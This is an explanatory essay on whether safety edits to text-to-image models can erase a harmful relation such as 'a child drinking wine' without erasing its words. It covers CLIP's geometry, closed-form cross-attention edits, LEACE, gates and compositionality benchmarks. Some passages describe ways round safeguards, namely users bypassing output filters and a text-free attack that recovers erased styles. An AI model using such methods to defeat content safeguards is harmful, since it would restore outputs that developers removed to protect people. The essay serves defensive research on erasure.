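# Can a Safety Edit Erase a Relation That Text Encoders Barely Represent?

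## What a safety edit is and what it means to erase a relation

The harm in the prompt "a child drinking wine" comes from how its words are linked, since it is a child who is drinking the wine. Pictures of children, of people drinking and of bottles of wine are all ordinary, and an image generator that could not produce them would be a worse tool. Text-to-image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, learn such links from huge collections of captioned images. Developers sometimes want a trained model to lose one of these links, and they can try a safety edit, which is a change to the model's weights or internal vectors meant to stop one kind of output.

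A relation links two objects. It can be an action, such as drinking or chasing, or a position, such as on or left of. Each object fills a role in the relation. In "a dog chasing a child", the dog is the chaser and the child is the chased. The first object, the relation and the second object together form a relation tuple. *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives child-drinking-wine as an example of a tuple to remove. It also lists what should survive the edit, such as an adult drinking wine or a child next to a wine bottle but not drinking. Preserving these is the hard part, because an edit could stop a model from drawing children who drink wine by stopping it from drawing children at all. Whether an edit can remove the relation and leave the words alone depends on whether the model represents the relation separately from the words,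 and on whether the edit acts on that representation.

### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released generators, is the usual test bed for this kind of work. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a start token and an end-of-text token. A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP as their encoder. CLIP is an image-text model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million captioned images (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In each layer of the encoder, self-attention mixes information from other positions into each position's vector. The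 vectors from the last layer are called the token states.

CLIP masks its self-attention so that information flows only from earlier words to later ones. The state for "child" is identical in "a child drinking wine", "a child drinking milk" and "a child beside a wine bottle", because the words before it are the same. In the first phrase, only the states from "wine" onward can hold the whole relation.

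Radford and colleagues applied CLIP's training objective to the pooled embedding, not directly to the token states. The pooled embedding is a single vector, the final state at the end-of-text token projected into a space that captions share with images. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each caption with its own image and lowered it for every mismatched pair in the batch. Researchers widely use CLIPScore, the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a text, to judge whether an erasure worked. CLIPScore depends on the text only through the pooled embedding.

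The picture itself forms by denoising. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller array, the latent, and a network learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy latent $z_t$ at step $t$, given the encoded prompt $\tau(y)$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2 .$$

To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often in fifty steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels.

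Text enters at every step through cross-attention, the layers through which the generator reads the token states:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image being generated, whose features at that layer are $\varphi(z_t)$. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of a key. For each image patch, the layer computes a weight for every token state and uses these weights to sum the values.

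Stable Diffusion reads all the token states, while CLIP similarity uses only the pooled embedding. If an edit lowers CLIP's similarity between "a child drinking wine" and pictures of it, the token states may still contain enough information for a generator to produce the scene. Similarly, the token states may encode roles even if the pooled embedding records only the words.

The separation is incomplete, though, and an edit to CLIP's end-of-text state may also change the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces. The model always passes 77 token states to the image network, and it fills the unused positions by repeating the end-of-text token. If each word is one token, "a child drinking wine" yields a start state, four word states, an end-of-text state and 71 padding states that nearly copy it. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) tested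 what each group contributes, using 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a training image. They set chosen states to zero and compared the new image with the original using a copy-detection score, counting anything above 0.5 as a copy. The score was 0.42 without the word states, 0.95 without the one end-of-text state, and 0.07 without the padding. For these prompts, the generator therefore relied mostly on the padding states, which are near-copies of the state used for the pooled embedding. The numbers may not carry over to a new prompt about a dog and a child, because memorised prompts are an unusual sample, or to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads with a neutral token.

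Among newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add T5, a language model trained on text alone, and take CLIP's pooled embedding as an extra input. FLUX.2 uses a large language model as its encoder. Some recent models have dropped the pooled embedding. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing it by setting it to zero in FLUX schnell. On prompts of 77 tokens, the images were about as good as before. On prompts of ten tokens, ImageReward, a learned estimate of how much people would like an image for its prompt, fell from 6.2 to 4.5. Prompts that state one relation are short, so the pooled embedding may matter more for them than you would expect from the trend toward dropping it.

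Even with a richer encoder, the generator may not take the relation from it. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced the text encoder states in Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models with vectors that carry only each word's meaning and its position in the prompt. The images were about as good as those made with the full states. If the image network infers who does what, an edit to the encoder may have very little of the relation to remove.

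### Concept erasure and the places where an edit can act

Most safety edits to image generators have been concept erasure, which removes a named thing, style or theme from what a model can generate. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the goal simply: a prompt that contains the concept should no longer yield images typical of it. The developer usually picks a substitute. To erase Van Gogh's style, for instance, training pushes the model's noise prediction for "Van Gogh" towards the one that the original model makes for "artist":

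$$\min_\theta \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c_{\text{target}}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $c_{\text{erase}}$ and $c_{\text{target}}$ are the encoded texts for the unwanted concept and its substitute, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights. This formula does not confine the change to Van Gogh, so many methods add a term that holds the model's behaviour steady on a list of things to keep.

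An output filter would avoid that problem, but Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that filters misclassify images and that users easily bypass them, whereas an edit stays in the weights even when a developer releases them.

An edit to the text encoder acts before any image exists. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces HiRM, which changes only the weights of the encoder's early layers to move the target concept's final state in a chosen direction. Such edits are attractive because an edited encoder can be put into any generator that uses the same encoder, and HiRM's does transfer to Flux. Since FLUX.1 takes only the pooled embedding from CLIP, the edit presumably works there through that vector. A second survey, *Erasing Concepts, Steering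 Generations* (2025), describes encoder edits as lightweight but with varying trade-offs between precision, efficiency and semantic coverage.

Other edits change the cross-attention weights, mostly $W_K$ and $W_V$. These edits can have a closed-form solution, so the developer computes the new matrix directly instead of training it. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, takes sets of concepts to erase, to substitute and to preserve, and computes an update that also leaves many of the weights at zero. Relations are difficult to edit this way because $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply each token state separately. With CLIP as the encoder, the state for "child" is identical in the wine prompt and the milk prompt, so no change to these matrices can give that state a different key or value in the two prompts. The edit has to work on later states, which already contain information about "wine", and its precision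 is limited by how much the encoder makes those states differ between the prompts.

The remaining option is to change how the generator denoises. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods only redirect the path from text to image and leave the model able to draw the concept. Its evidence is an attack that recovers a concept without using any text. On Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 68% of the time after AdvUnlearn, an edit that had reduced the success of ordinary Van Gogh prompts to zero. *VisualErase* trains the denoising network on pairs of images, one with the concept and one with only the concept removed. After this training, the text-free attack failed every time. Such pairs are straightforward to build for a style or a face, but for a relation the developer would have to decide what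 the child in the second image should be doing instead.

### A contrast set for relations

A few dozen prompts will usually show whether an edit has erased an artist's style. An erased relation needs a more careful test, because several quite different edits all make "a child drinking wine" disappear. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), a paper from language research, defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs close to a given one, with their correct answers, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every item right. For an erased relation, the natural contrast set consists of prompts that differ from the erased prompt in only one respect.

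Let $p_0(x)$ be the share of images generated from prompt $x$ that match it before the edit, and $p_1(x)$ the share afterwards. A precise edit brings $p_1$ close to zero for the target and its paraphrases and leaves $p_1 \approx p_0$ for all other prompts. CLIP does not generate images, so the similarity between the prompt and matching images replaces these shares. The table shows the expected pattern for each of four outcomes.

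| Prompt | Example | Precise erasure | Erasure of the words | General damage | No effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Target | a child drinking wine | gone | gone | worse | unchanged |
| (b) Paraphrase with none of its words | an eight-year-old sipping merlot | gone | mostly unchanged | worse | unchanged |
| (c) Same participants, harmless relation | a child beside a wine bottle | unchanged | worse | worse | unchanged |
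| (d) Same relation, other participants | a woman drinking wine; a child drinking milk | unchanged | worse | worse | unchanged |
| (e) Swapped roles | a child chasing a dog, after erasure of "a dog chasing a child" | unchanged | gone | worse | unchanged |
| (f) Unrelated relation | a lamp on a table | unchanged | unchanged | worse | unchanged |

The paraphrase in row (b) is a weaker test than it looks, because encoders give similar vectors to words with similar meanings. An edit that suppresses everything near "child" and "wine" will probably suppress "eight-year-old" and "merlot" too. An edit that fails on (b) has missed the relation, but one that passes may only have erased the words more broadly, which rows (c) and (d) would reveal.

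Swapped roles need a separate example because the roles in "a child drinking wine" cannot sensibly be swapped. This is the only row that separates a relation from a set of words. Nie and colleagues define a concept combination as a conjunction, such as kids *and* drink *and* wine. A conjunction has no roles, so "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog" are the same combination. An edit aimed at the conjunction could remove both and still pass every other row. For wine, a prompt such as "a woman drinking wine beside a child" is a similar test, because it contains all the words of the target but the child is not the one drinking.

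Evaluators of concept erasure already use parts of this set. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), evaluations increasingly report how well an edited model preserves near neighbours of the erased concept, how it handles compositional prompts and whether paraphrases bring the concept back. The benchmark in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests whether, after erasing "vehicle", the prompt "red car" still produces a vehicle and images for "traffic light" have become worse. But its prompts combine objects with attributes, which have no roles to swap.

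The comparison with the unedited model matters most in row (e), because generators often fail there without any edit. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 images but did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog". *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) built its benchmark, RoleBench, to test this asymmetry by pairing the common and rare directions of ten actions, including chasing, carrying and feeding. If a developer erases the common direction and the rare one fails, that failure is not evidence of damage if $p_0$ for the rare direction was already near zero. In that case, the row cannot distinguish precise erasure from erasure of the words. The test needs a pair that the unedited model draws reliably in both directions.

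## What theory allows an edit to separate

To erase "a dog chasing a child" precisely, an edit has to change what the generator draws for that prompt without changing what it draws for "a child chasing a dog". The two prompts contain the same words, so an edit downstream of the text encoder can treat them differently only if the encoder represents them differently. Precise erasure is impossible if the representations are identical. It is possible but difficult if they are almost identical, and a short calculation shows how difficult.

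### The argument for collapse

Call the encoder's output for a prompt its code: all the token states for Stable Diffusion, the pooled embedding for CLIP similarity. Let $\tau$ be the encoder, $G$ everything that comes after it, and $G'$ the same network after an edit. The argument has two premises:

- The edit changes only $G$.
- The encoder gives prompts $a$ and $b$ the same code, so $\tau(a) = \tau(b)$.

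It follows that $G'(\tau(a)) = G'(\tau(b))$ for every possible edit. Both prompts produce the same image from the same starting noise, so an edit that removes the scene for one removes it for the other. The unedited model also produces the same image for both prompts, so its output did not depend on the roles even before the edit.

Codes that are close but not identical call for a bound. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Let $D(c) = G'(c) - G(c)$ be the change that the edit makes to the output for code $c$, and let $t$ and $n$ be the codes of the target and of a neighbour that should survive. If $D$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

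$$\lVert D(t) - D(n) \rVert \le L\,\lVert t - n \rVert .$$

A precise edit must make a large change $D(t)$, of size $M$, while keeping $D(n) = 0$. This requires $L \ge M / \lVert t - n \rVert$. For unit vectors with cosine $\rho$, the distance $\lVert t - n \rVert$ is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, so the edit must be steeper when the codes are closer.

A neural network's output can change sharply over a small distance, so the bound does not rule out a precise edit. But an edit that fades that sharply may miss paraphrases of the target. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, measured distances from "dog" in CLIP's embedding space and found "cat" at 0.419 and "pig" at 0.466, but "service dog" at 0.533 and "guide dog" at 0.539. An edit that starts at "dog" and fades evenly with distance would therefore affect cats before guide dogs. To cover guide dogs and spare cats, the edit would have to fade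 quickly in some directions and slowly in others, and the developer cannot identify those directions from distance alone. Relations probably have the same problem, since "a child beside a wine bottle" may well be closer to "a child drinking wine" than "an eight-year-old sipping merlot" is.

The argument does not rule out an edit to the encoder itself. The encoder receives tokens in order, and the two chasing prompts are different sequences, so further training could make their codes more distinct. This is harder, because the developer would have to teach the encoder a distinction it lacks before removing one side of it. The argument also still limits an edit to a single layer of the encoder, which can only use differences that the earlier layers preserve.

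The codes may also be close when pooled but differ token by token, and Stable Diffusion uses the token states. Cross-attention's weighted sum stays the same if these states are shuffled, so "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog" would give the same result if each state depended only on its own word. But CLIP's states also depend on position and on the words before them. The state for "child" can reflect "dog" and "chasing" in the first prompt, but only the article in the second. The token-level codes therefore generally differ, but whether the difference is large enough to use has to be tested.

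### Does CLIP's geometry force codes together?

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason to expect collapse in the pooled embedding. They argue that if a model compares images and texts by the cosine similarity of unit vectors and gets the basic content of scenes right, it must fail at attribute binding (which object is red), spatial relations and negation.

The argument begins with a scene that contains two objects, $x$ and $y$. Its embedding should be similar to the embeddings of both objects and dissimilar to those of all others. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector that does this best. If the object vectors point in sufficiently varied directions, they sum to roughly zero, and the best vector is

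$$\mathbf{i}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{i}(x) + \mathbf{i}(y)}{\lVert \mathbf{i}(x) + \mathbf{i}(y) \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{i}(x)$ is the embedding of an image of $x$. In other words, a scene is the normalised sum of its objects.

An attribute slightly shifts an object's embedding. The embedding of a red car is $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(\text{car}) + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$, where $\delta$ is small, $\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$ is the text embedding of "red", and $p$ depends only on the angle between the object and the attribute. If "red" is as close to "car" as to "ball", and the same is true of "black", then the embeddings of a red car and a black ball have exactly the same sum as those of a black car and a red ball, so the identical-code premise follows for attributes.

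The result for spatial relations is weaker. Kang and colleagues encode the relation by adding a small perpendicular vector $\mathbf{e}$ to $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x,y)$. They then compare three images. The first shares an object's location in the frame with the second, and shares the relation between the objects with the third. Each similarity should give a positive dot product, but the best vectors satisfy $\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_2 = -\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_3$, so the two products can't both be positive. This shows that the space distorts relations, but not that it merges them. In this construction, "left of" and "right of" receive opposite vectors $\mathbf{e}$, which gives the two scenes a cosine of $1 - 4\delta + 2\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.002$, the cosine is 0.992, so the scenes' embeddings are very close but distinct.

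The proof also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that there are fewer objects than the space has dimensions, that the objects are mutually exclusive, and that each has a single representative image. It also assumes that the object vectors cancel out, but earlier work that Kang and colleagues cite found CLIP's embeddings concentrated in certain directions.

I think the weakest step is going from requirements to an optimum. The requirements on content are inequalities, and many vectors besides the plain sum satisfy them. For instance, an image of a car and a ball must be closer to "car" than to "tree". An encoder could add a small component that marks which object is red and still meet the requirements on both content and binding. Kang and colleagues show that adding random noise leaves the two embeddings nearly parallel, but a learned component need not behave like random noise.

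Measurements on real encoders support close codes more than identical ones. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested image embeddings from ten encoders. On clean photographs of two objects, a small classifier trained on part of the pooled embedding distinguished left from right with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99, so the embeddings did differ, but similarity with captions was at chance. A search through a million captions found wording that picked up the difference for only one of the ten encoders. On artificial images in which two cut-out objects swap places, pooling lost which object was on which side for nine encoders, although the features of individual image patches kept it. If CLIPScore does not distinguish two scenes, that is therefore weak evidence that an edit could not separate them.

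As a remedy, Kang and colleagues keep the individual token and patch vectors. They trained a small network on the similarities between every token and every patch, and tested it on a four-choice task about where two objects are, where chance is 25%. Ordinary CLIP scored 30.5% and the new scorer 62.6%. A scorer given only the pooled embeddings got 25.4%. Part of the gain came from replacing the vectors for words like "left of" with fixed ones; without this step, the new scorer got 48.6%. CLIP fine-tuned on the same data scored 25.5%, which suggests that it is hard to teach an encoder relations, though the training set was small.

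### What a one-target edit does to a neighbour

Cross-attention edits make the cost of close codes easy to calculate. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced a closed-form edit that later methods, including *Empty SPACE*, still build on. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. In the form that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use, the new key or value matrix $W'$ minimises

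$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first sum gives each concept to erase, $c_i$, the output of its substitute, $c_i^*$. The second keeps the outputs of the preserved concepts steady. The last term keeps the whole matrix close to the original, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ measures the overall size of the change.

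The simplest case has one target state $t$, a desired output $v^*$ and no preserved concepts. The objective is then $\lVert W't - v^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(W't - v^*)\,t^\top + \lambda (W' - W) = 0 .$$

Write $\Delta W = W' - W$ and rearrange:

$$\Delta W\,(t t^\top + \lambda I) = (v^* - Wt)\,t^\top .$$

Since $t^\top (t t^\top + \lambda I) = (\lambda + t^\top t)\,t^\top$, the solution is

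$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wt)\,t^\top}{\lambda + t^\top t} .$$

For any other state $n$, the output moves by

$$\Delta W\,n = \frac{t^\top n}{\lambda + t^\top t}\,(v^* - Wt) .$$

The edit moves the neighbour $n$ in the same direction as the target $t$, and moves it $t^\top n / t^\top t$ times as far. For unit vectors, this ratio is the cosine $\rho$. The regularisation weight $\lambda$ cancels out of the ratio, so a weaker edit is no more selective than a stronger one.

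Gandikota and colleagues match a concept to its substitute at the last token. In "a child drinking wine", that token is "wine", so the relevant neighbours are the states for "wine" in prompts such as "a woman drinking wine".

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) measured CLIP cosines of 0.992 between captions that differ in a relation and 0.943 between captions that differ in a colour. At a cosine of 0.992, the edit moves the neighbour 99.2% as far as the target. If the edit moves the target to the output for its substitute, the neighbour ends up almost at that output too.

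A developer can insist that the neighbour stay exactly where it is, by requiring $\Delta W\,t = v^* - Wt$ and $\Delta W\,n = 0$. The smallest change that does both is

$$\Delta W = (v^* - Wt)\,u^\top, \qquad u = \frac{t - \rho n}{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

Without the constraint on $n$, moving the target the same distance takes $u = t$, which has length 1. Protecting the neighbour therefore needs a weight change $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large, or about 7.9 times at $\rho = 0.992$ and 3.0 times at $\rho = 0.943$. At $\rho = 0.992$, the edit has to amplify the target's component along the direction of the constrained $u$, which is only 0.126. Any other prompt with the same component moves just as far, even if it is unrelated to the target.

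These numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not measure what would happen in a generator. The cosines come from pooled embeddings of captions several sentences long, and the two versions of each caption share most of their sentences. Token states from a short prompt could differ much more. The embeddings also share a mean, which raises the cosine of every pair. If that mean made up 90% of each vector's squared length, subtracting it would turn 0.992 into 0.92 and 0.943 into 0.43.

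Listing concepts to preserve helps in practice, but the list may have to be long. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve about 500 others to avoid nearly all interference with artists on neither list. When Xue and colleagues compared several methods on objects, Unified Concept Editing reduced accuracy on the erased objects from 83% to 1%, but also reduced accuracy on related objects that should have survived from 81% to 15%. Their own method, which fine-tunes the generator with lists of synonyms to erase and neighbours to keep, kept 80% accuracy on neighbours outside its training lists but left 26% accuracy on new synonyms. For a relation, the equivalent lists would be the paraphrases and harmless variants in the contrast set.

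### When a relation leaves no linear trace

The one-target edit moves a vector without accounting for what distinguishes it from its neighbours, whereas *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) starts from that distinction. Suppose $X$ is the code of a prompt about a dog and a child, and the label $Z$ records which one is chasing the other. LEACE changes the codes as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting $Z$ from them.

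The method rests on an equivalence. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the mean code is the same for every label, which is also exactly when every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with $Z$. One direction is easy to see: a linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on the mean of that class, so equal means leave it nothing to work with. The edit that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change is

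$$r(x) = x - A^{+} P A\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]) .$$

Here $A$ rescales the codes so that they vary equally in all directions, $A^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a two-valued label has at most one such direction. If the codes have zero covariance with the label, there is no such direction, so $P = 0$ and the edit leaves every code unchanged, with $r(x) = x$.

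The two methods would therefore fail in opposite ways on an encoder that ignores roles. The one-target edit would erase the words, moving "a child chasing a dog" exactly as far as "a dog chasing a child". LEACE would leave both prompts unchanged.

LEACE also has a different goal from a safety edit. It removes the distinction between the two prompts, so a generator might then draw a dog chasing a child for both. Even without a linear trace, a nonlinear network might still recover the roles. A trace can also cancel out across a dataset. For example, making the dog the chaser could shift codes one way when the other participant is a child and the opposite way when it is a cat. The average shift would be zero even though each pair has a clear trace. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes protecting a label across a whole dataset from protecting it within each part. For a safety edit,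 the relevant trace is the one among prompts that share the target's words.

### Linear edits and gates

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, argue that damage to neighbouring concepts is a general problem for edits that change only cross-attention weights. They first prove a Lipschitz-type bound. If $E$ is the array of token states for a prompt, the change in a cross-attention layer's output is at most a weighted sum of $\lVert \Delta W_K E \rVert_F$ and $\lVert \Delta W_V E \rVert_F$ over the layer's attention heads. These terms must be large for the target's states to erase it, but small for other concepts' states to guarantee that those concepts survive.

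Lee and colleagues then ask how small they can be on average. They model the token states of the remaining concepts as a mixture of Gaussian clouds, where cloud $r$ has weight $\pi_r$, mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For prompts of $m$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W E \rVert_F^2 = m \sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \lVert \Delta W \mu_r \rVert_F^2 .$$

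A preservation list can shrink the second term by protecting the means, but the first term grows with the size of the edit, whatever its direction. In the worked example above, holding one neighbour fixed multiplies $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$ by about 63 at a cosine of 0.992 and by 9 at 0.943, so the first term grows by the same factors.

This does not prove that linear edits must damage other concepts. The quantity in the formula controls an upper bound on the change in the output, and the actual change can be much smaller. The model also assumes that states vary equally in every direction. If real token states hardly vary in some directions, a large edit confined to those directions could do little harm.

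The proposed alternative is a gate, a small nonlinear module that takes the whole prompt as input and applies the weight change only when it detects the target. In Lee and colleagues' example, the gate opens for "Bill Clinton" but not for "Bill Murray", although both contain "Bill". Their ablation is the fairest test of the theory because it removes the gate and keeps the rest of the training. When the method erased 50 celebrities, a face classifier still recognised 9.8% of images of the targets without the gate and 0.4% with it. For 100 other celebrities, it recognised 84.0% without the gate and 88.3% with it, compared with 90.9% in the unedited model. The gate helped, but the linear version also preserved most of the model's ability to generate the other celebrities.

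Relations are likely to be harder for linear edits than names are. Suppose codes were simple sums of their words, as in Kang and colleagues' geometry before normalisation. Then

$$\text{child drinking wine} = \text{child drinking milk} + \text{woman drinking wine} - \text{woman drinking milk} .$$

A linear edit that leaves the three harmless prompts on the right unchanged has $\Delta W = 0$ on each of them, and therefore on their combination, so it cannot change the target. Rescaling each sum to unit length does not alter this. A nonlinear gate could solve the problem by opening only when the components for "child" and "wine" are both large. But "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog" would still have the same sum, so the gate would open for both. Even a nonlinear edit can separate those two prompts only if the encoder's codes differ from a sum of word vectors in a way that depends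 on who is chasing whom.

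## What compositionality benchmarks show

Most tests of relations measure only a model's behaviour. Typically, an image-text model such as CLIP receives a photograph and two captions that contain the same words, such as "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog". The score is how often the model assigns the higher similarity to the correct caption. A model that represents a caption as a bag of words, which records the words but not their order or how they relate, scores 50%, the level of chance, because it represents both captions identically.

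### Four tests of image-text models

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 hand-written items, each with two images and two captions. In one item the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. Guessing gives 25% on the text score and 25% on the image score. It gives one in six, or 16.7%, on the group score, because the two correct pairings must have the two highest of the four image-caption similarities. The small CLIP model ViT-B/32 scored 30.8% on text, 10.5% on image and 8.0% on group, while crowdworkers scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%.

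Near-identical caption embeddings would explain why CLIP's image score is so far below chance. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the caption embeddings, $i_1$ and $i_2$ the image embeddings, and $\bar{t}$ the average of the two captions. CLIP picks the right image for both captions only if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 - t_2)\cdot(i_1 - i_2) > \lvert\, \bar{t}\cdot(i_1 - i_2) \rvert .$$

The right side measures how much better the average caption matches one image than the other. If the captions are almost identical, the left side is close to zero and the same image usually scores higher for both. The text score has a similar condition, with $(t_1 - t_2)\cdot\bar{i}$ on the right, where $\bar{i}$ is the average image. Both sides of that condition shrink as the captions get closer, so even a tiny difference between the captions can satisfy it if the difference points in the right direction.

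Models fail some Winoground items for reasons other than trouble with relations. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Winoground has only 400 items, so setting these aside leaves few for any one kind of relation.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO, for Attribution, Relation and Order. Its relation part has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. Each case has a photograph cropped to two related objects, a true caption, and a false caption that swaps the objects, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP originally scored an average of 59% across relations, with 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

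Yuksekgonul and colleagues also suggest why CLIP may not learn who does what to whom. They shuffled the words of captions in two standard collections and tested how well models matched the captions to photographs. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. CLIP is trained on the same kind of matching, so it could do well in training without learning these relations.

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tests spatial relations with 820 photographs of household objects. One set of four shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table, and the four captions differ only in the preposition. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the correct caption 31.0% of the time. Chance is 25%, and people scored 100%.

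Kamath and colleagues then tested whether a preposition corresponds to a consistent direction among CLIP's image embeddings. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under a table, and added that of a bowl under a table. The result should be closest to the embedding of a bowl on a table, but such analogies worked only 9% of the time, compared with 61% for colours. If text embeddings behave the same way, a linear edit could not rely on one shared direction for "under". Training data is a likely cause, since common spatial prepositions appear in only 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a large web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP.

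These tests can also be too easy, because a wrong caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" can be rejected without looking at the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 CLIP models with two text-only models, one that estimates whether a sentence is plausible and one that checks its grammar. The text-only models beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from earlier benchmarks, including ARO.

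To fix this, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that fit the image. They then selected items so that the right and wrong captions were equally likely to score higher on plausibility or grammar. One pair is "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" and "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". The text-only models fell to about 50%. In 2023, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 69.2% when the wrong caption replaced the relation and 61.4% when it swapped two objects, while people scored 97% and 99%.

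SugarCrepe also showed that much of CLIP's apparent improvement on an older test of swapped captions came from learning to recognise badly written captions. Fine-tuning CLIP against swapped captions raised its accuracy on the older kind of swap from 71.6% to 94.5%, but on SugarCrepe's swaps only from 63.3% to 76.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning without swapped captions had already reached 70.8% on SugarCrepe's swaps.

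### Recomputed scores

In October 2026, Garg and Shani scored three models with a single script, so their scores are easier to compare than scores from separate papers. SigLIP is a later image-text model than CLIP and was trained with a different objective. All values are percentages, and chance is 50%.

| Test | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARO, objects swapped around a relation | 51.8 | 53.3 | 46.3 |
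| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 61.5 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 69.3 | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| SugarCrepe, object replaced | 90.6 | 94.0 | 95.4 |

The ARO score for CLIP ViT-B/32 is lower than the original 59% because Garg and Shani average over all examples, so frequent relations count for more. With nearly 24,000 cases, SigLIP's 46.3% is too far below chance to be sampling error. The model must be slightly but consistently biased toward the wrong captions, perhaps because of how they are worded. The differences on SugarCrepe's object swaps mean little because that part has only 246 items, which makes each score uncertain by about six points either way.

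The bottom row matters most for safety edits. All three models detect a changed object over 90% of the time, but are much worse at detecting when the same objects have swapped places. The gap remains in a larger model. When Hsieh and colleagues tested a CLIP model with 2.5 billion parameters, it scored 96.7% on replaced objects and 62.2% on swapped ones.

### Position and roles in generated images

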